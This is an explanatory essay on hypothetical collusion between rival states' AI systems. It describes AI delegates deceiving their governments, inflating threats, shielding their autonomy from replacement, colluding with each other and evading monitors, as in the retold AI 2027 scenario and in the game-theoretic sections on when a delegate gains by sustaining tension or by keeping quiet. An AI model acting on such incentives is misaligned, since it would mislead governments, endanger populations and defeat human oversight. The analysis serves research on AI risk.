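# Collusion between the AI systems of rival states, and its effect on bargaining and arms races

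## Rival states, the AI systems that act for them, and what collusion means

Collusion between the AI systems of rival states is a hypothetical failure of delegation, with no known documented case. Two hostile governments each rely on an AI system to assess the other, advise on policy or negotiate, and the two systems secretly work together at the governments' expense. The subject draws on the economics of price-fixing among firms that ought to compete, the study of war and bargaining, and research into AI systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended.

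### The race ending

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give one detailed, fictional picture of collusion between rival states' AI systems in *AI 2027*, published that April. The scenario imagines how a race for superhuman AI between the United States and China might go, though they concede that much of it is guesswork. It follows two companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, and forks when OpenBrain's oversight committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, a model that some of the company's researchers distrust. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose real purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

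By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 is far beyond the best human experts in every field. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations, and the system that should monitor it no longer works. Only DeepCent-2, the weaker Chinese AI, understands the situation. It recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. Although the two have somewhat different goals, they reach an agreement "to support one another's interests against the humans".

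Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build new weapons, including hypersonic missiles, drone forces and the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months it can produce weapons to counter them. The generals set aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop and speed up Agent-5's deployment. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments then set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual regulations don't apply. Some of the new factories make weapons and some make consumer goods, but most of the capacity goes into building more factories. By the end of the year, the factories are producing a million robots a month.

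In 2029, when both countries are full of new weapons, their leaders agree to end the buildup. The AIs propose the main term of the treaty, a joint successor called Consensus-1 that is supposed to serve both nations. The two sides' AIs design it together, and each country replaces its old system with it under international monitoring. The treaty is a sham that lets the two misaligned AIs settle matters between themselves without fighting. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

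Kokotajlo and colleagues state outright that the two AIs have an agreement, and that the treaty is a compromise between them. They don't say that the AIs planned their matching warnings together, only that the Chinese AIs were making the same argument. The warnings come directly after the agreement in the text, so it is natural to read them as its first result, but readers who remember the two AIs staging an arms race together, as many tend to, go a little beyond what was written. Each AI had reason enough to warn on its own, since the warning brought it autonomy and factories at home. The scenario also leaves open whether the warnings were false when the generals heard them. A year later both countries do have frightening new arsenals, which each built because of what its own system told it about the other.

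A conspiracy would therefore explain the central episode about as well as two ambitious systems independently doing the obvious thing. The two explanations call for different remedies, because cutting a secret channel between the systems would help against a conspiracy but do little if each system was pursuing its own ambitions.

### Two principals, two delegates

In economics and political science, a principal is a party on whose behalf someone else acts. The two principals here are states, each taken together with its leaders. Each has a delegate, an AI system that assesses, advises, negotiates or acts for it. The principals are rivals but share some interests. Neither wants a war that would leave both worse off, or an arsenal that it needs only because the other has one. Each delegate is supposed to serve its own principal, and the delegates have no official relation to each other unless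 the states create one.

Governments have long been able to check a single disloyal adviser's warnings against what the rival actually does. If the American system warns that China is arming when it is not, satellites and spies should eventually show that the warning is false. This check is weaker when the American and Chinese systems both urge their governments to arm, because each helps to make the other's warning true.

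Assuming one AI delegate per state is a simplification. In AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors, each only a month behind it. Having several delegates might help a country, since one could expose another, or hurt it, since more parties would have something to trade.

None of this would matter if each delegate wanted exactly what its principal wants. A system is misaligned when its goals differ from those that its developers or its principal intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, the stated goal allows an interpretation that nobody wanted. For example, if developers train a warning system by penalising it for every attack it misses, but forget to penalise false alarms, they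 will get a system that warns too often, when they wanted an accurate one. In goal misgeneralisation, the stated goal may be good, but the system learns a different one that produces the same behaviour during training and testing, so the difference shows only after deployment.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that a capable system with any of a wide range of final goals would seek power and its own preservation, because both help with nearly any goal. If they are right, a delegate could care about its budget, its access and whether its principal replaces it, even if it did not care about war or peace in themselves. A separate worry is that continued tension would serve those interests, because a frightened government gives its adviser more to do.

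### What counts as collusion

In their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note that collusion has no universal definition, but usually means secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of one or more others. The standard example is firms that jointly hold prices above the competitive level. In the case of rival states, the colluding parties are the AI delegates, and the losers are their principals, the states themselves.

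Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. Two delegates that passed each other hidden messages would be colluding explicitly. In a tacit case, the American system might exaggerate Chinese strength, and the Chinese system might keep quiet even though it could easily show its own government how to refute the claim. The American system would do the same when the Chinese system exaggerated American strength. The two systems never communicate, but each keeps quiet because the other does, and would speak up if the other did.

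Software may have colluded in the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all non-monopoly markets. They consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude. They infer collusion from prices, and selling petrol is very different from diplomacy, but the case shows why an investigator who looked only for messages between the systems could miss the harm.

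The definitions fit AI systems imperfectly. It can be hard to ascribe intent to a simple pricing program, and laws about collusion may not cover one. The line between explicit and tacit collusion may also blur when machines can communicate in forms unlike human speech. Hammond and colleagues add that for the decisions of two systems to become correlated, information must pass between whatever determines those decisions, but it need not travel as a message from one system to the other. A common cause, such as a process that shaped both systems, is enough. Correlation is necessary for cooperation but doesn't establish it, so two delegates can act in step without cooperating.

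Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" more broadly than the market example suggests. Economists mostly use the word for agents with mixed motives, which gain by cooperating but also have some incentive to compete. Hammond and colleagues also include agents whose interests align from the start but whose cooperation humans don't want, so that the agents are jointly misaligned. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 have mixed motives, because they want different things and have to strike a bargain.

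### Four explanations for the same warnings

Suppose the AI systems of two rival states warn their governments, in the same month, that the other side is preparing for war. The systems might be colluding. They might be raising the alarm separately because each gains from it, which is parallel interest. They might both be honestly mistaken for the same reason. Or they might be cooperating with permission, for instance by comparing sensor data under an agreement between the states, and have found real evidence. We can tell these possibilities apart by asking three questions.

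| | Does each delegate report what it estimates? | Does each keep to its course because the other does? | Do the principals lose by it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parallel interest | No | No | Yes |
| Shared error | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cooperation that the principals authorised or would welcome | Yes | Yes | No |

A government cannot read any of these answers off the warnings themselves.

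Collusion and parallel interest are the hardest pair to tell apart. In the clearest case of parallel interest, each delegate does better by exaggerating, no matter what the other does, so they have nothing to agree on or enforce. Collusion matters when a delegate would be tempted to stop cooperating. If an American system could win its government's lasting trust by exposing the Chinese one, but holds back because the Chinese one could do the same to it, the two have an understanding, even if neither has stated it.

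One could test whether the American delegate is colluding with the Chinese delegate by replacing the Chinese delegate with a scrupulously honest one while holding China's actual conduct fixed. The American delegate was colluding if its warnings then stop, and acting alone if they continue. China's conduct has to be held fixed because China would probably build fewer weapons with an honest adviser. The American delegate would then have less to point to, and its exaggerations might shrink for that reason alone. Holding China's conduct fixed is possible in a simulation but close to impossible in the world.

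AI systems can share errors without any bad motive. Developers in rival countries train their systems on overlapping text, and if that text presents rising powers as bound to fight, both systems may overestimate the chance of war. Hammond and colleagues list "homogeneity and correlated failures" among the risks of networks of AI agents. In the scenario, the rival systems are more closely linked, because DeepCent runs and further trains the weights (the learned parameters) of Agent-2, an American model that China has stolen, before it trains models of its own. Two delegates partly derived from the same model could well share some of its mistakes. It is not known how large this effect would be between the systems that real states use.

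The line between shared error and parallel interest is also less clear than the table suggests. For example, rival states might each use a warning system like the one above, which loses points for missed attacks but not for false alarms. The two systems have parallel interests if they estimate the danger correctly but report it as higher, and they share an error if training has distorted the estimates themselves. Their behavior looks the same from outside in either case, and a large neural network may have no separate, readable "estimate" to compare with its report.

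Authorised cooperation fails the definition of collusion because it is neither secret nor harmful to the principals. Diplomats might let two systems search for treaty terms that both sides could accept, and the whole point would be for the systems to cooperate. Some unauthorised cooperation belongs here too. If two delegates, without asking anyone, exchanged accurate information that stopped a false alarm from turning into a war, they would have broken the rules, and their principals might still be glad of it. (They might also shut both systems down the next morning, since a delegate that contacts the enemy on its own judgement could do it again with worse judgement.)

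Permission alone is weak evidence that AI systems are not colluding, however. In the race ending of AI 2027, both governments authorised the joint design of Consensus-1, and monitors watched the old systems being removed, but neither government had a true account of what it was authorising. AI 2027 also describes a jointly designed successor as a promising way to make treaties hold, once people know how to align systems that powerful. The kind of system that ruins both countries in the story would then be sound, because the AIs that built it would have different goals.

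### What these systems do in late 2026

The United States military has probably adopted AI faster than most outsiders realise. In December 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its entire workforce. The platform started with a version of Google's Gemini and later added Grok and ChatGPT, as Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. By May 2026 the department had deployed more than 100,000 AI agents through it, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Pentagon deploys 100,000 AI agents, escalating algorithm warfare with China*. Most of them presumably do office work. But SOFX's *Pentagon signs AI deals with eight tech giants for classified military networks* lists agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and five other companies to provide AI on classified networks, for purposes that include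 supporting decisions in combat.

Agent Network is the closest thing to a delegate in the sense used above. The department launched it in June 2026 with its commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The official release, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the system is meant to shorten the time between receiving intelligence and giving commanders options. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the aim is to cut that time to seconds, and mentions continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents. Humans still choose the targets, according to *The Machine Staff*, a War on the Rocks commentary on AI's effect on military headquarters.

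That commentary describes a 2025 comparison at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system drew up courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of its solutions were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their solutions were viable. The conditions favoured the AI system, since a single vendor had cleaned and standardised the data beforehand and the exercise was a two-week sprint. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. Even so, an officer who receives a plausible plan in under a minute has a strong reason to start from it.

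Army Cyber Command plans to use AI agents to attack networks as well as defend them. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that the command was deciding task by task what the agents would be allowed to do on their own. For now, he said, a human remains in the loop for all of their work (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026).

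Diplomats are at an earlier stage. *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, in Nextgov/FCW, reports that the US State Department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI, runs its own chatbot, StateChat, across the department, and teaches staff when to doubt its answers. Kirill Dmitriev, a special envoy of President Putin, told a conference in November 2026 that AI helps in preparing for negotiations, according to *AI assists in preparing for talks*, from the Russian state news agency TASS. He said one can ask a model what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then ask how the draft could better reflect Russia's position. Dmitriev is one of the Kremlin's main channels to the American envoys on Ukraine, but he did not say whether he had used AI in those talks, as the Romanian outlet Gândul noted in *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența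 artificială*.

None of these accounts describes delegated bargaining. To bargain for its government, a system would need a mandate, a line to the other side's system and some authority to make or accept offers, and the accounts describe none of the three. In each account, a person on the system's own side receives its output and decides what to do with it. The accounts also give no reason to think that any of these systems pursues aims of its own. The nearest thing to contact between the two sides' systems would be indirect, and would occur if both sides drafted as Dmitriev suggests, because text from one side's model would then reach the other's in the documents that diplomats exchange.

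Agent-5 started the buildup through advice, without the power to negotiate. This required access to intelligence and commanders who listened to it and habitually agreed. Agent Network already has access to intelligence and an audience of commanders, at least in a limited form, but outsiders cannot judge from press releases how often officers overrule it. The accounts cover the United States and, in little detail, Russia, but do not establish what China's armed forces and foreign ministry use.

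## Why continued tension can pay the AI systems on both sides

A government that feels safe can control its AI delegate closely. Officers can check each recommendation, and auditors can finish examining a new version of the system before it is used. Fear makes these checks harder to justify. If an attack could arrive within minutes and an officer needs twenty minutes to approve a response, the government has a reason to let the system respond alone. If the rival seems to be building data centres, the government builds more of its own, and the delegate gets more computing power. The government also reviews the system less thoroughly, because review takes time and outside reviewers would have to see secrets.

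Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes how economic or national competition moves decisions from people to AI systems. People check the output carefully at first, but after months without a correction they drop the check to save time, and the companies or countries that keep checking fall behind. Hendrycks expects power-seeking systems to speed this up by persuading their overseers to give them more freedom. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivalry also changes how much danger officials will accept. They cite the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and think officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of their AI if the alternative was to fall behind. (Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere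 at three in a million.) Both works describe what competition tends to do, but neither measures how much autonomy AI systems gain from a given level of fear.

If Bengio and colleagues are right about power-seeking, a delegate with almost any goal would welcome these gains. Most of the burden of tension falls on people rather than delegates, since people pay for the weapons through their taxes and they or their children guard the border.

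War, unlike tension, would threaten the delegates themselves, because data centres, power stations and chip factories would be obvious targets, and a defeated government's AI system might not outlast the government. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein points out that war between AIs and humans destroys resources the two sides could have divided. War between rival states would likewise destroy resources that their delegates could have divided. A delegate that values its autonomy and its hardware therefore does best when tension stays high but never turns into war.

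### A worked example

Suppose relations between two states can be calm, tense or in crisis, and that the delegate would lose 100 in a war. The number is invented to illustrate how the incentive works.

| | Calm | Tension | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of autonomy to the delegate | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Chance of war | 0.1% | 2% | 15% |
| Expected loss from war | 0.1 | 2 | 15 |
| Net value to the delegate | 1.9 | 4 | −7 |

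The delegate does best under tension, but its principal gets nothing from the delegate's autonomy and faces twenty times the chance of war that it would under calm. If each column describes one year, the chance of war over a decade is about 18% under tension and 1% under calm.

The result doesn't depend much on the figure of 100. Tension remains the best condition for the delegate as long as its loss from war would be between about 15 and 210. It prefers calm if the loss would be larger than that, and crisis if it would be smaller. So a delegate with copies stored out of the war's reach would be more dangerous than one that would be destroyed along with the capital.

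The delegate also has to be able to keep tension from becoming a crisis. Aiming for tension is worthwhile only if the chance of accidentally causing a crisis is below about 19%. Real crises have often surprised the people managing them, so a realistic estimate of that chance might deter a careful delegate.

Whether the delegate prefers tension or calm can depend on its patience. Suppose it loses 100 in a war, along with its autonomy for good, and must choose one condition and stay there. Its choice then depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values the next period relative to the present one. With a discount factor of 0.95, permanent tension is worth 58 to the delegate and permanent calm 37. With 0.99, tension is worth 134 and calm 173. The preference switches at about 0.984. A very far-sighted delegate would therefore choose calm, while one that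 expects a newer model to replace it next year would choose tension. This counts somewhat against the common view that long-term planners are the AI systems to worry about. But a far-sighted delegate could also use tension for a few years to gain a secure position and then make peace, roughly as the two systems do in *AI 2027*.

So far the two delegates only have parallel interests, and neither needs an understanding with the other. But together they might create more tension than either wants. Suppose that warnings from one delegate are enough to produce tension and that warnings from both produce a crisis. Each delegate would then want one of them, but not both, to issue warnings. An understanding would be useful for keeping the tension from becoming a crisis.

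### Theories of biased decision makers

Economists and political scientists have studied similar incentives in human leaders. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) defines a leader's political bias as the share of a war's gains the leader would receive, divided by the share of the country's wealth the leader has at risk. A general who would get 30% of the gains and has 10% of the wealth at risk has a bias of 3. A leader whose two shares are equal has a bias of 1 and counts as unbiased, because the leader's gains and losses are in the same proportion as the country's.

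In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. An unbiased leader expects to gain 20 and lose 30, so stays at peace. A leader with a bias of 3 counts the gain as 60 and wants to fight. If only one leader is biased, the other can buy peace with a payment of 10, which the biased leader counts as 30. If both have a bias of 3, both want war and no payment can stop it. Two unbiased countries can always avoid war if they can make such payments and the receiver can commit to peace afterwards.

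An AI delegate might have a higher bias than any general, since it has so little to lose from the deaths. Jackson and Morelli's model doesn't fit this case perfectly, however, because their biased leader gains by fighting and would start wars. The delegate in the worked example gains only while nobody fights, so it would work to prevent both a war and a lasting settlement.

Governments might give a delegate this sort of bias on purpose. Jackson and Morelli find that when countries can make payments to avoid war, at least one of them does better by choosing a biased leader, who can extract more from the other side. In their example, the stable outcome has one leader with a bias of 3 and the other unbiased, and the unbiased side pays. If the countries choose their leaders before they know how much a war could win them, they sometimes end up fighting. A ministry that tuned its negotiating system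 to be tough would also be risking war for a better deal, even if the system worked as designed.

A leader may also prolong a conflict that he regrets. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) assume that citizens know much less about foreign dangers than their leader does, so they can't judge whether a war was sensible when it began and judge it by the outcome instead. Dismissing leaders who lose deters reckless wars, but it gives a leader who is already losing a reason to fight on, because stopping would cost him his office.

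A delegate that has exaggerated a threat is in a similar position. If tensions eased, its principal would have time to check the old warnings against the facts and might replace the delegate. If the delegate values that outcome at −20, even the crisis in the table, at −7, is better for it than calm. This can happen even if the delegate didn't want a crisis when it first exaggerated the threat. A government that promises to scrap any system caught raising a false alarm may therefore discourage the first exaggeration but make later ones harder to retract.

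Advisers have no armies, so it takes another model to explain how one could move two governments at once. In the model of Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), two leaders each choose to act as a hawk or a dove. A third player, the provocateur, lives in one of the countries, knows how hawkish its leader is, and can do nothing except send a public message. A leader's gain from acting as a hawk is

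$$\mu - c + (d - \mu)p$$

where $p$ is the chance that the opponent acts as a hawk, $c$ is the leader's own cost of being hawkish, $\mu$ is the benefit of being aggressive towards a dove, and $d$ is the harm of being caught as a dove by a hawk. When $d$ is larger than $\mu$, fear of a hawk makes a leader more hawkish. For example, if $\mu$ is 2, $d$ is 6 and $c$ is 4, the gain is $-2 + 4p$, so this leader turns hawkish on deciding that the opponent is more likely than not to do so.

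The provocateur sends the message only when the leader at home is a moderate who would otherwise have stayed dovish. The other country knows this and expects the moderate to be frightened, so it becomes hawkish. The moderate expects that and becomes hawkish too. The message works even though everyone knows what the provocateur wants. It harms every type of leader in both countries, even the hawks at home who share the provocateur's preferences, because all of them would rather face a dove. Baliga and Sjöström's real example is Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI. They write that militants it sponsored attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, that India mobilised, and that Pakistan then moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. That relieved the pressure on extremists whom the ISI supported.

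Baliga and Sjöström find that adding a second provocateur, so that each country has one, can make peace more likely. Each provocateur's message, or silence, reveals something about the leader at home, and that information can make the leader abroad harder to frighten. Two delegates that both exaggerate therefore won't necessarily produce twice as much tension as one.

A more serious limit applies when $d$ is smaller than $\mu$. A leader who expects a hawk then backs down, so a hawkish provocateur can't manipulate anyone. In a later paper, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2016) find that this happens when conflict is very damaging, as it presumably would be between two nuclear powers. This is only partly reassuring, because they also find that more damaging conflict makes each side more willing to challenge the other, so tension could be high even without a provocateur.

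Unlike these models, *Collusion Among Adversaries* (Malis 2025), a set of workshop slides, presents a model in which two hostile leaders help each other. A hawkish leader wants to stay in office, but voters who feel safe would prefer a dove. So the hawk sends a hostile message to the foreign leader, who mobilises to avoid being caught off guard. The foreign leader is then better prepared, and the voters see a real threat and keep their hawk. Mobilisation leaves the hawk worse off if fighting starts, so the scheme makes sense only for a leader who values office highly. It can work even if the voters see the message, because once conflict is likely, they care about who will handle it best rather than who started it.

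Malis notes that the hawk can equally stand for a military and the voters for its civilian government. That relationship is close to the one between a delegate and its principal. He applies the model to Bismarck, who provoked France in 1870 when he wanted the smaller German states to unite under Prussia, and to South Korea in 2024. On his reading, President Yoon's government sent drones carrying propaganda leaflets over North Korea because it needed a visible threat to overcome its opponents at home. Kim Jong Un didn't mobilise, and Yoon's attempt at martial law failed. If Malis is right, such a scheme depends on the rival finding it worthwhile to react.

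### The Cold War record

The Cold War is a good place to look for these incentives in people, because large organisations on both sides depended on it for four decades. In July 1955 the Soviet air force displayed its new M-4 bomber near Moscow, reportedly flying some of the same aircraft past twice to make the fleet look bigger. American intelligence later projected that the Soviet Union would have as many as 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but it had fewer than 200. After the Soviets launched Sputnik in 1957, one American estimate was that they would have about 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. By September 1961 analysts had used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate of launchers in place to between 10 and 25, when the true number was probably about four.

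Disagreements within the American government tended to reflect budget interests. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave high figures for Soviet missiles, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower ones. This looks like threat inflation, in which an adviser reports a rival as stronger or more hostile than the evidence shows.

But much of the error had other causes. American analysts could see very little of the Soviet Union before the U-2 spy plane began flying over it in 1956, and even afterwards the flights covered only part of the country. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also boasted about his missiles, because boasting was cheaper than building them. His boasts helped the American Air Force make its case, though he didn't intend that, and they left his country worse off when the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

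In the early 1980s the KGB ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, officers sent home alarming reports that they didn't believe, because Moscow had asked for them. This could happen even if no officer wanted war, or even tension, as long as each knew what sort of report headquarters liked.

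Two writers from the European peace movement argued that the Cold War blocs sustained each other, and neither argument depends on a secret agreement between Washington and Moscow. The historian E. P. Thompson, in his essay *Notes on Exterminism* (1980), described weapons establishments that reinforced each other, with hawks in one bloc strengthening hawks in the other. Mary Kaldor, in *The Imaginary War* (1990), argued that the confrontation also held each bloc together by giving the United States a reason to lead Western Europe and Soviet leaders an excuse to hold down Eastern Europe.

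Critics answered that the conflict was real. Fred Halliday, a scholar of international relations, objected that theories of this kind explained the Cold War by the needs of each bloc and neglected the contest between two incompatible social systems. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, in *We Now Know* (1997), drew on newly opened communist archives and put much of the blame for the Cold War on Stalin, which leaves less to be explained by the benefits each side got from the conflict. The end of the Cold War is also a problem for Thompson and Kaldor's theory. American military contractors stood to lose a great deal when Mikhail Gorbachev made peace, and they didn't manage to keep the confrontation going. A defender could reply that the theory predicts this, since each establishment needed the other as an enemy and the Soviet Union had stopped acting as one.

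On balance the record shows parallel interest, mixed with ignorance and bluff. If the Air Force had been colluding with its Soviet counterparts, it would have given lower figures once they stopped exaggerating American strength. Nothing suggests that it would have. It was arguing with the Army, the Navy and Congress, and a high estimate helped it in that argument whatever Soviet officers were telling the Kremlin. (A truly tacit understanding would leave few documents, so the archives can't rule one out completely.)

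There is better evidence that the superpowers colluded to keep a war small. In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea. The US government knew but kept quiet, because publicity would have brought pressure to widen the war. Both governments hid this from their own publics, who were probably safer as a result. This resembles the worked example, in which the delegates have most reason to cooperate when a crisis is close.

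### When tension would not pay

We can't tell from the human record whether tension would benefit an AI delegate, because an AI delegate is a much easier target than an air force. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to attack rival AI projects that threaten them. They describe an escalation from espionage to covert sabotage, such as insiders tampering with a model's weights or training data. The next steps are cyberattacks on the cooling and power of data centres, and then missile strikes. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and spies could still get in.

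In the worked example, a modest risk of this kind is enough to make the delegate prefer calm. If tension brings a 10% chance of an attack that would reduce the delegate's payoff by 25, the value of tension falls from 4 to 1.5, below the 1.9 that it gets from calm. But any estimate of how often such attacks would happen is a guess. Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind attacks on projects that could give one state lasting dominance, and they want states to spare ordinary AI services. A delegate that wrote threat assessments and made no bid for dominance might be spied on but rarely attacked.

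Fear could also lead officials to restrict their AI systems, rather than hand over control as the argument at the start of this section assumed. A government that believes an enemy has tampered with its AI has good reason to isolate the system, check its work by hand or go back to an older version that it trusts. Which reaction is stronger probably depends on whether officials fear being slow more than they fear being betrayed, and a delegate couldn't be sure of that in advance.

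Calm may offer AI systems more than tension does. Commercial companies own most of the computing power that AI runs on today, and trade lets them buy chips and sell services across borders. In the example, the delegate's autonomy under calm is worth 2, and the delegate would prefer calm if that value rose above 4.1. Hendrycks's own account makes this plausible, because in his story business competition alone is enough for AI systems to gain bank accounts, open-ended tasks and the power to hire and fire. If calm does offer more, the systems lose this reason to keep two states at odds, though that does little to address the broader worry about people losing control of AI. A delegate that only a military would employ has the strongest reason to prefer tension, since peace would reduce demand for it.

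The model also assumes that the delegate cares what happens to it. Goldstein argues that future systems will have goals, partly because companies are trying to build systems that pursue them and partly because training already produces them in games. But a system can play to win without caring whether anyone switches it off afterwards. If a delegate has no goals beyond its current task, the figures of 2, 6 and 8 don't measure anything.

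Such a delegate could still end up inflating threats. Suppose a defence ministry tries several systems, keeps the one whose warnings seem most useful, and trains the next version on its reports. In a tense year, officials may well prefer the system that warned them most. After a few rounds they would have an alarmist adviser that wanted nothing, much as the KGB got alarming reports from officers who didn't believe them. A ministry could select for accuracy instead by checking old warnings against events, but it is hard to disprove a warning quickly when the war might still come. Unlike the delegate in the worked example, this adviser would have no interest in protecting its data centres, and so no reason of its own to stop sounding the alarm when a crisis was near.

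## How AI systems of rival states could reach and keep an understanding

Parallel interests are enough to keep two delegates exaggerating until one could gain more by turning on the other. For example, an American delegate might be able to prove that the Chinese delegate has been misleading Beijing about American plans. If Washington passed the proof to Beijing, Beijing might stand down some forces, and the American delegate would earn its government's gratitude and perhaps a larger budget. But the Chinese delegate could retaliate in kind. A delegate might also be tempted to help its own state win the contest outright, leaving no rival to worry about.

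Each delegate gains by being the only one to talk, yet both do worse if both talk than if both keep quiet. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, game theory's standard example of separate interests leading to a result that nobody likes. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use the same game as a model of collusion among AI systems that are tempted to report each other. (Confusingly, "cooperation" in this game then means the thing that the governments should fear, and "defection" means telling them the truth.)

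### How patient the delegates must be

Suppose a delegate gets $t$ in every period in which tension lasts and neither delegate exposes the other. If it exposes the other, it gets a larger reward $w$ in that period. The understanding then collapses for good, and the delegate gets only $p$, which is less than $t$, in every later period. With a discount factor of $\delta$, keeping quiet forever is worth $t/(1-\delta)$, and talking now is worth $w + \delta p/(1-\delta)$. Keeping quiet is at least as good if

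$$\frac{t}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; w + \frac{\delta p}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{w-t}{w-p}$$

The numerator is what the delegate gains today by talking, and the denominator is that gain plus $t-p$, the amount it loses in each later period.

Let $t$ be 4 and $p$ be 2, roughly the values of tension and calm in the worked example above. The threshold is 3/5, or 0.6, if $w$ is 7, and 8/10, or 0.8, if $w$ is 12. A delegate with a discount factor of 0.7 would therefore keep quiet if the reward were 7 but talk if it were 12. Both delegates have to meet the condition, each with its own numbers.

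A delegate that expects a newer model to replace it, and doesn't care what happens after that, gives less weight to the future. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 40% chance of replacement each year, its effective discount factor is 0.57, just too low for the easier case. Replacement hardly matters if the delegate expects its successor to share its goals. In the worked example, a very patient delegate preferred calm to tension, because tension would eventually lead to war. An understanding to prolong tension would therefore appeal to delegates with discount factors between about 0.6 and 0.98.

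The formula assumes that the payoffs stay the same from period to period and that no one knows when the last period will come. If both delegates knew the date on which their governments would retire them, each would betray the other in the final period, so neither would have a reason to keep quiet in the period before that, and so on back to the first. The formula also assumes that the other delegate notices a betrayal after one period. If a delegate could feed its government secrets for five periods before anyone noticed, collecting 7 each time, it would need a discount factor of about 0.9 instead of 0.6 to keep quiet. Finally, a delegate couldn't retaliate if Beijing scrapped it immediately, although the delegate that exposed it would still lose the tension it had been benefiting from.

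When the condition holds, an understanding could last, but the delegates may not reach one. It is also rational for each delegate to always expose the other if the other does the same. Duclaux and colleagues note that how players come to settle on the cooperative outcome still needs to be explained.

### When one side could win outright

Helping one's own state to a decisive victory is a much bigger temptation. If $w$ is 100, the threshold rises to 0.98, and if $w$ is 1,000, to 0.998. These figures are too low, because they assume that the delegate falls back to $p$ afterwards, but a delegate whose state has won for good has no rival left to punish it. Suppose victory yields $v$ in every period from then on, where $v$ is larger than $t$. Victory is then worth $v/(1-\delta)$ in total, and the understanding $t/(1-\delta)$. Patience raises the value of both, so the delegate does better by seizing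 victory at any discount factor.

A risky attempt is less tempting, because if it succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise destroys the delegate, it is worth making only when $qv$ is larger than $t$. If $v$ is 20 and $t$ is 4, the chance of success has to be above 20%. Two evenly matched delegates might therefore keep an understanding for years and lose it in the month when one state nears a breakthrough. From then on, only a binding commitment, which neither could break, would hold them to it.

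Human conspirators have few ways to bind themselves like this. Bengio and colleagues think superintelligent AI systems might cooperate more easily than people because they could communicate quickly, examine each other's workings, or use better decision theory.

### Copies of one system

Rival states could end up with closely related AI systems, because spies can steal a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues consider collusion particularly important when it is between instances of one superintelligent system, or between a system and improved versions of itself, because such systems are likely to share the same goals. Systems that want the same outcome have little reason to betray each other.

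However, two copies of a system agree only if they care about something in the world, such as whether systems of their type gain control, no matter which copy brings it about. If each copy wants more computing power for itself, they want the power for different machines. Further training by the thief could also change the stolen copy's goals. The later scenario from AI Futures Project deals with this by supposing that Agent-4 has learned to protect its goals from retraining. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers take its weights because it hopes to find an ally in DeepCent's model.

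Selfish copies might still cooperate if they follow functional decision theory, an unusual approach that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were deciding for every system that runs the same reasoning. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes this as cooperation based on logical correlation rather than causal influence. A delegate that expects its copy to match its choice foresees only two possible results, 4 if both keep quiet and 2 if both talk. It rules out the 7 it would get by talking alone, so it keeps quiet even in a single-period game. But an American copy and a Chinese copy would have different instructions and intelligence reports, and they might well choose differently just when one had a much better opportunity than the other.

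Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to get information for others during their attack this year on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This looks irrational for each agent individually. But these agents were pursuing a shared goal inside a single evaluation, while the AI systems of rival states would be serving governments hostile to each other.

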